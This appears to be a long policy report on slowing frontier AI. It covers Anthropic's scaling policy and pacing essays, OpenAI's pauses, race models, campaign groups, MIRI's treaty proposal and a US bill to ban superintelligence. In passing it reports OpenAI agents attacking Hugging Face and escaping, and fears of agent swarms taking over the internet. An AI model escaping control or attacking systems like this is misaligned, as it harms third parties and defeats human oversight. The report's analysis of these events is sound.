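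Days after the pause ended, news emerged that OpenAI had fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack. Balesni and Korbak said managers had objected to their contacts with outside safety groups, and all three warned that the dismissals would frighten colleagues into silence. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), and told NPR that the three had repeatedly broken its rules on sensitive information. It also said it agreed with their recommendations and did not punish people for raising concerns. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Even if the company's account is true, fear of dismissal could weaken internal criticism. That fear also adds to the arguments over whether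 safety staff should stay at all.

By December OpenAI was asking for rules that would bind its competitors too. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman say that pausing had put the company at a competitive disadvantage. They propose that every developer have to show that its safeguards work before its models pass agreed levels of capability, starting with proof that people can monitor the models. They do not say where the first level should be or what would count as proof.

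## Anthropic: building frontier AI in order to make it safer

Anthropic is an attempt at harm reduction in AI. Its founders started it in 2021 because they believed that a careful frontier developer could make the whole industry safer. Other companies copied its safety policy, and several governments wrote similar requirements into law. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the policy's promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. By the end of the year it had delayed training its next model and was asking for laws to slow the whole industry, while outside evaluators estimated that it was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

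### The case for a careful leader

Dario Amodei began working on AI in 2014 and soon had to decide whether he should be in the field. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains the answer that led to Anthropic. Many groups can build powerful AI, and the danger depends on how carefully they train a model, whether they test their safeguards, and whether they hold the model back when something looks wrong. Amodei argues that if careful people refuse to build AI, the world will lose its benefits or authoritarian governments will build it first.

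The argument so far is the same as the older chemist's advice to George, and it covers only the models that Anthropic builds. The race to the top is supposed to extend the benefit to other companies' models. Amodei expects competitors to adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes and to match practices that help Anthropic recruit. He also expects published analyses of risk to improve public oversight of the industry.

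Amodei's most specific evidence concerns recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He names no company or practice, so outsiders cannot check the claim. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the effects are usually good but worries that some candidates praise the practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care about it.

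Amodei acknowledges that the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." He adds in a footnote that it still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is behind. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore encouraging others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, when it could have had some of the same influence from second place. To justify leading, Amodei has to show that the extra influence outweighs the extra speed. He answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

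### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to show why adding a competitor to an AI race might be dangerous. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a level of precautions, p, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus precautions wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − p.

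A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team does not care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its precautions by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth p × e, so the team gains ε × p × e/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous, which costs ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at p = μ/(e × n). The risk of disaster is then

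1 − μ/(e × n)

or zero if μ is at least as large as e × n. The table shows the risk when μ is 1, which means that the most skilled team's advantage over the least skilled is worth as much as dropping all precautions.

| Teams | Skill unknown, enmity 1 | Skill unknown, enmity 0.5 | All skill levels known, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 83% |

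Adding teams makes disaster more likely both when skill is unknown and when every team knows every other team's skill. When each team knows only its own skill, the effect depends on how much skill matters. Another team still adds danger if skill matters little, but can reduce it if skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ (the importance of skill) of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

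Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and think splitting them up would help only in very specific situations. A group that left OpenAI founded Anthropic, which later turned down OpenAI's approach about a merger. By the formula above, a third team entering a race between two others would have to reduce enmity by a third to keep the risk the same.

The model cannot refute the idea of a race to the top, because its teams cannot publish a safety technique, shame a rival or lobby for a law. It also does not include timing, so it cannot show whether another team makes AI arrive sooner. In the model, though, one more competitor gives all the others a reason to take fewer precautions, and a careful newcomer has to outweigh that harm.

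### Holding back the first Claude

Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in 2022. It says that it used the model for safety research instead of releasing it, and that it did not want to speed up progress in AI. It released Claude to the public only in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, when the release would no longer give people more capable AI than they already had.

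This is the clearest case of Anthropic giving up a lead to avoid acceleration. If a public Claude would have caused the same sensation as ChatGPT, the decision postponed the chatbot race by several months. Its effect on the arrival of powerful AI is much less certain, since Christiano and Habryka disagreed about whether withholding ChatGPT would have delayed it by one week or 16. The restraint also lasted only until OpenAI released its own chatbot. OpenAI gained the public's attention and Anthropic entered the market as a follower, which, on Amodei's own theory, gave it less influence over other developers' safety practices.

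### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind from an AI company. Anthropic committed to putting a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, in place if a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping to make biological weapons. If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would pause development and deployment.

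Anthropic (2026) reports that the policy worked partly as intended. To meet the third safety level, the company built increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. It applied that level to the relevant models in May 2025. Managers had to treat the safeguards as a condition of launching a model, which put safety work in a stronger position than OpenAI's Superalignment team ever had.

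The policy also spread. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and some companies built comparable filters against biological weapons. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, count 11 other companies with such frameworks. They say the frameworks were also a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. These laws require frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

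This is the best evidence for the race to the top. Anthropic went first, its main competitors followed quickly, and lawmakers then made part of the practice compulsory. But a company can copy a safety framework without adopting the caution behind it. Publishing a plan is also a weaker commitment than meeting a fixed safety standard. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had already promoted such policies, so another developer might have gone first if Anthropic had not existed.

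### Version 3.0

Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, the same day Amodei met Hegseth about the Pentagon's demands. In the new version, Anthropic removed language describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, in which every company would be safer if all held back, but a company that holds back alone loses ground. If Anthropic stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, less careful companies might take the lead, and Anthropic would no longer be able to do useful safety research.

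Anthropic gave other reasons too. It had expected that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would be clear enough to persuade companies and governments to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them does not prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Some of the strictest security measures may be impossible for one company to implement alone, and the US government had shown little interest in requiring them of everyone. The old rules also gave Anthropic a motive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

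The promise always had an exception. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of its danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then urge the US government to act. The exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct people who thought the promise was binding.

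| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause, unless a rival is going ahead without equivalent ones | No promise to pause |
| Stronger future safeguards | Anthropic's own commitments, which it could relax if rivals lagged | Mostly recommendations for the whole industry |
| Existing safeguards | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| Plans | Broad standards for later levels, largely undefined | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap of specific but non-binding goals |
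| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |

Anthropic also promised to try to match any competitor whose safeguards were more effective and cost about the same. If Anthropic justifies going ahead by comparing its risks with its rivals', its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, must approve the report.

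Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but came to see it more favourably. They write that Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise and pause, which it believed would put it behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little danger even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and say why. They prefer the third because honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company will not follow. They also value the Risk Reports, since a model can be dangerous inside a company before the public sees it.

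They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that a leading developer was frightened, and a report acknowledging a high risk while justifying a release will not have the same effect. Other companies might cite Anthropic to justify weakening their own promises without adding anything in return. The new system also relies mostly on Anthropic to set its own goals, judge its progress and decide what to redact. They argue that a company that believes only collective action will work should campaign harder for regulation.

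They observe that the new policy changes who has to move first. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high standard and could lower it if others did not follow. Under the new one, which is close to the opposite of the race to the top, it starts lower and adopts stronger safeguards if others do or if it has a clear lead.

Later outside reviews of the Risk Reports answered some of the criticism, since the reviewers did not simply approve them. In May METR (2026) reviewed the first report's claims about AI that automates AI research and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees with the company that the models it had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning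 threshold. Critical reviews can embarrass Anthropic but do not oblige it to stop.

Anthropic also began to ask for stronger rules. In June it wrote that a worldwide slowdown would probably be good, but warned that rivals would overtake any company that stopped alone (TechCentral.ie, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, 2026). Days later Amodei called for binding regulation under which the government would block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

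### The turn to pacing

On 12 September 2026, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), joining the call for pacing that AI company employees had made in their July letter.

Amodei gave two reasons for the change. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

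He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. By 2026 researchers could learn a great deal from existing models, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He gave the delay a purpose, much as Berg's group did in 1974. But someone who thinks safety research needs powerful models will always expect to learn more from the next model than from the last, so this argument alone isn't enough to decide when to slow down.

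Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its own employees.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, with some way to check compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Parekh (2026) reports in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with the essay by that evening.

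*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) helps explain why the first step matters. It models two companies whose progress raises the chance of a disaster that would end both businesses. Once that danger is high enough compared with the profit from further progress, each company wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, both will stop by a definite point. If each finds out only after a delay, they may race until disaster strikes. If each has too little trust that the other is rational, they always race until disaster strikes.

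Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing how capable the teams are makes a race more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh consider a different kind of information, whether a rival has stopped. Evaluators inside a company would learn both, so their task is to confirm a slowdown without revealing how the company builds its models. Even then, quick detection does not always help, because with a moderate level of trust it can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first.

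The second essay followed on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. It outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous training as well as releases. It also proposed a legally required waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, before a developer could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A public agency could extend the waiting period.

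Anthropic took smaller steps immediately. It delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay, and that the company had also paused some model launches. As an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research.

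### How much time the measures buy

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated what each measure would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median figures, all very uncertain.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
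|---|---|
| Six-week training delay, with research continuing | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait, kept up while AI research becomes automated | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it automates nearly all white-collar work |
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same milestones |

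The first figure is so small because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the six weeks. They can improve their methods, so the model they start training in January may be better than the one they would have started in November. Lifland thinks this estimate of the delay is slightly too low. The legal figure leans high, since it is based on the assumption that every small improvement has to wait. The estimates also measure only time, and six weeks of security work could be useful even if it did not delay powerful AI.

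The delay may have cost Anthropic less than its length suggests. The company's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Other news may have moved the price, but investors do not seem to have expected much harm to the business.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) found the 14-day wait so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its own AI, in which case the waits would gain 84 days in total. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay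 that outcome, whatever its competitors do, and that Anthropic could simply abandon the project.

Häggström is generous to Anthropic in his arithmetic, since Lifland estimates a gain of only two to four weeks. But his conclusion depends on how likely catastrophe is if Anthropic continues, and on what its rivals would do if it stopped. Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risks very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He does not say what evidence would change his mind, so this promise is even vaguer than the one Anthropic dropped in February.

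Lifland accepts more of Amodei's approach but disagrees about the time needed. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so will probably require an agreement with Beijing. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. Amodei puts the American lead at six to 12 months. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the more important American advantage is computing power, about nine times China's, which will matter more as AI takes over research. If Parrack is right, the United States can delay for longer than its lead in months implies, provided it keeps that advantage.

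### Who sets the pace

David Karpf, who studies the politics of technology, objects to Amodei's role in setting the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), written between the two essays, Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but says that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which could drop them once they got in its way. He also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking the company public.

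Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have government authority. Karpf predicts that evaluators who earn a fraction of what Anthropic's engineers do will eventually apply for jobs there, and that the arrangement will come to resemble the one between Enron, the energy company, and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved its fraudulent accounts.

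The charge that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself fits the September essay better than the November one. By November he wanted a law under which the government could block training, states could set stricter rules, and companies would remain liable for the harm they cause. Fortune (2026) reports that he had also told critics that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier developers and favour smaller ones, for example by exempting companies below a certain revenue. This answers the complaint about small competitors, but it is a weaker reply to the complaint that Anthropic wants to make its own existing practices compulsory, which would burden its large rivals more than itself.

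Karpf's worry about dependent evaluators has some support. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. That is a good reason if the aim is to slow the industry, but the redactions leave the public unable to check the conclusions. A government evaluator could see the same material and report on it without the company's permission.

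Anthropic's rivals could not simply have agreed among themselves to slow down, because competition law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support, and he asked for a narrow exemption for safety talks. On 18 September, six days after his essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports the subscribers' claim that public support for pacing by the companies' leaders amounted to an unlawful deal.

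The suit may fail, because saying in public that everyone should slow down is different from agreeing to do it. Even so, it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the detailed talks that a joint slowdown would need. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Without an exemption or guidance, a company can still slow down alone or ask for a law that binds everyone. Anthropic has slowed down a little on its own and has often asked for such a law.

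### Influence, speed and the missing comparison

Anthropic has clearly influenced its rivals' procedures. The safety frameworks of 2023 are the strongest example, and embedded evaluators may become another, since Amodei says a White House accord has recommended similar steps for the whole industry. There is much less evidence that Anthropic has led rivals to make large sacrifices. OpenAI's pauses of August and September 2026 were a larger sacrifice than publishing a framework, but they followed its own agents' escapes. They also came before Anthropic delayed any training, even though OpenAI has the worse safety record.

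The evidence of acceleration is also strong, though the acceleration is harder to attribute to one company. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the result. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

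Anthropic can also speed up AI development through its revenue, because investment in chips depends partly on revenue. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. In 2026 it was growing at a rate of eight times a year. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic's about ten times, so Anthropic accounts for much of the faster growth. Some of its customers would have bought from OpenAI or Google if Claude had not existed, but a successful third company probably also enlarged the market and forced the others to spend more.

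The break-even test shows how much risk Anthropic would need to have removed. With the same invented values as before, a company that brings powerful AI forward by six months adds 1 percentage point of risk, so it has to remove at least 5% of a 20% risk to compensate. If it brings AI forward by a year, it has to remove 10%. Anthropic's support for regulation would lower that threshold if it made binding rules more likely. Nobody knows the true figures, and filters against biological weapons could plausibly remove more than 5% of the risk or much less.

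Measuring Anthropic's effects would require comparing the world to one without it. Its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and strengthened the safety staff, who lost a struggle over computing power in 2024, though the staff might have lost even with their help. OpenAI might have moved more slowly with one less competitor, or faster if it had kept the engineers who left. A safety framework might have appeared a year later, or regulators might have written a stricter one without a company's framework to follow.

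The 14-day wait is a smaller test of the race to the top. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks within months of Anthropic's, but that required little sacrifice. They would lose research time by adopting a waiting period, and neither had announced one by early December.

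## Campaigns to pause or ban advanced AI

Anthropic hopes to slow the industry while competing in it. Several campaign groups reject that approach and want governments to stop companies from building more powerful AI. Their best-known appeal, an open letter of March 2023, called for a six-month pause, but no pause followed. By autumn 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain had proposed bans on superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at nearly every mental task. The American ban had little chance of passing, but members of Congress were also proposing the strongest AI regulation yet.

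### Two open letters

The Future of Life Institute published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause had to be public and verifiable and include every important developer, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them. More than 27,000 people had signed by early May, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three DeepMind scientists and Elon Musk.

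Like the biologists of 1974, the signers said what the halt was for. But they defined its end mainly by a length of time, and gave no test for whether the new rules were good enough for training to resume.

The Future of Life Institute published its second appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The single-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that this can happen safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". It sets no date and addresses no particular government. By July 2026 it had more than 71,000 signatures.

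The statement's supporters range from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Such a wide group could agree partly because the statement leaves difficult questions open, such as who would decide whether scientists agree. According to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Russell saw it as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban "in the usual sense". On that reading, the statement is close to a very strict licensing rule, under which developers would have to prove that their safety measures were adequate before they built anything.

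The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not support that figure, because a person can oppose unregulated development and still want regulated companies to compete.

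### Protesters, lobbyists and a research institute

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023. It organises lawful protests and asks governments for a treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems. It also campaigns against companies that it says have broken their own promises. In 2025, 60 British politicians signed a PauseAI open letter accusing Google of breaking a pledge to publish safety information about its models.

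Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban and uses civil disobedience. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, which led to arrests. One of its founders, Guido Reichstadter, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in September 2025.

ControlAI, based in London, focuses on briefing legislators. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by ControlAI's director Andrea Miotti and colleagues, proposes banning superintelligence for 20 years while countries build institutions that could manage it.

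The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley spent most of two decades researching how to make advanced AI safe, then decided that this work was very unlikely to succeed in time. It now campaigns for an international halt.

| Campaign | What it asks for | Of whom | How the halt would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 | Pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | AI laboratories, then governments | After at least six months |
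| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Prohibition on superintelligence | Nobody named | Scientific consensus and public support |
| PauseAI | Treaty to pause the largest training runs | Governments | When developers can build such systems safely and under democratic control |
| Stop AI | Ban on superintelligence | Governments and the public | Never |
| ControlAI | Ban on superintelligence and binding rules for powerful AI | Legislators | After 20 years, in its 2024 plan |
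| MIRI | Treaty limiting training, chips and research | Governments, led by the United States and China | When leaders judge the danger under control, possibly after decades |

These groups share a goal but disagree about what would satisfy them. If researchers in 2030 found a reliable way to control superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute could support building it once the public agreed, but Stop AI would still oppose it.

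### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed plan for a halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its governing council, since most frontier development happens there. The coalition would limit the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

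The treaty would ban training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download when it was released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The treaty would therefore forbid new training runs at that scale, though people could keep using existing models.

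Frontier training can be monitored because it needs thousands of specialised chips. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would then monitor how owners used them. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

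These limits would not last by themselves, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. After t years, a model that once took 10^24 FLOP would take

10^24 / 3^t

which reaches 10^22 in about 4.2 years. By then, somebody could train it without asking permission. A single discovery could shorten that time, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of ordinary progress. The treaty would therefore also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could interview many of them and protect whistleblowers.

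The programme is very intrusive. Scher and colleagues admit that it would sacrifice useful AI, give up America's lead and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They think superintelligence controlled by a few people at one company would be a worse threat to freedom. That comparison supports the treaty only if superintelligence is really on the way, and readers who doubt this will see the treaty's drawbacks but no benefit.

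They reject partial halts for much the same reason as the AI companies do. By their estimate, a pause by the United States alone might last six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. The treaty would use export controls and sanctions against countries that stayed out, and as a last resort, members could disrupt a project to build superintelligence. It includes no plan for how China and the United States would avoid a war if either violated it.

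The plan is also becoming outdated. It concentrates on training because it was meant to take effect before AI could automate much of AI research. Scher and colleagues say that once models can do that, governments would also have to control how people run them, which would take more invasive measures. METR tentatively estimates that by October 2026 AI was already responsible for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. A treaty negotiated in 2027 might therefore have to restrict models that companies already use every day.

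### After the 2023 letter

No major developer paused because of the 2023 letter. In April of that year, Sam Altman said OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. Musk had registered his AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter appeared, and launched it in July.

Musk's conduct illustrates a common objection, that a pause helps whoever ignores it. The letter called for all the main developers to stop, which would have met this objection, but it had no means of making them. Its threshold also favoured companies that were behind. OpenAI was well ahead of most rivals in March 2023, and those rivals could have spent the six months catching up to GPT-4 without breaking the pause. Several companies might then have restarted level with one another, in the kind of close race that worried Armstrong and colleagues.

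Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, raised two more objections in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She argued that safety researchers learn by testing their ideas on capable models, so a pause would leave them working on weaker ones. She also argued that chips and ideas would accumulate during a pause, so progress could jump when it ended. Amodei later rejected the 2023 pause on similar grounds. Both objections apply more to a short pause on training than to the MIRI treaty, which would also restrict chips and research and has no fixed end date.

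AI ethics researchers criticized the letter for different reasons. Its first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the harms of large language models. The four replied within days, saying the letter dwelt on imaginary powerful minds and neglected what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. They wanted rules that would force companies to disclose how they built their systems and answer for the results.

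The letter mentioned propaganda and lost jobs, and it called for audits, liability and labels on synthetic content. But its main demand, a pause on larger models, would have left every existing product on sale and done nothing for people harmed by current models. The researchers therefore had good reason to fear that it would distract lawmakers. Supporters of the two causes have since agreed on some demands. In September 2026, the Future of Life Institute joined consumer groups such as Public Citizen and Consumer Reports in asking the Senate for binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits.

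Campaigners also risk their credibility each time they ask for a halt and the next model arrives without a disaster. Developers have trained many systems more powerful than GPT-4, and well over a billion people now use AI. The 2023 open letter that asked for a pause on training such systems did not predict that the next model would be catastrophic, but few people remember its exact wording. A group can reduce this risk by naming the capability it fears instead of the current best model, although it then has to define that capability.

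The signers still had some influence despite abstaining. On 25 March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate, which would stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law. Its opening section cites both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement. This is a small achievement after three years, since the bill has not passed, but the signers had helped to make a halt something a senator could propose.

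### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 3 September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House). Sanders was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI released Astra the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as AGI.

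The bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, and would pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that already existed. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

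The scope of a ban depends heavily on how it defines superintelligence. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar apply the term to AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, and to AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The 2025 statement used a much higher standard, AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. Astra or a similar model might already meet the bill's definition, in which case the permanent ban would cover products on sale and the temporary pause would have little left to regulate.

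The sponsors relied heavily on companies' own statements, and found some of their best material in safety policies written by people inside the industry. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop if they could not make their models safe, and says that none has taken meaningful steps to honour them. This is too harsh on OpenAI, which had paused some training in August, and it omits that Anthropic had withdrawn its promise in February. The argument is still effective, because the sponsors are asking the companies only to accept as law what they once offered voluntarily.

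Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that employees of AI companies also endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly and that nobody should gamble on it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks the current path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Both men combined the two stances by keeping their jobs while asking Congress to stop the work.

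Opponents object that China would keep developing advanced AI. Sanders answers that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and the bill would make it American policy to seek similar agreements on AI. But the ban would take effect in the United States whether or not China agreed. If Scher and colleagues are right about how quickly a Chinese company could catch up, the country would have only a few months to negotiate before it lost its lead. Export controls on chips, which the bill also favours, might give it more time.

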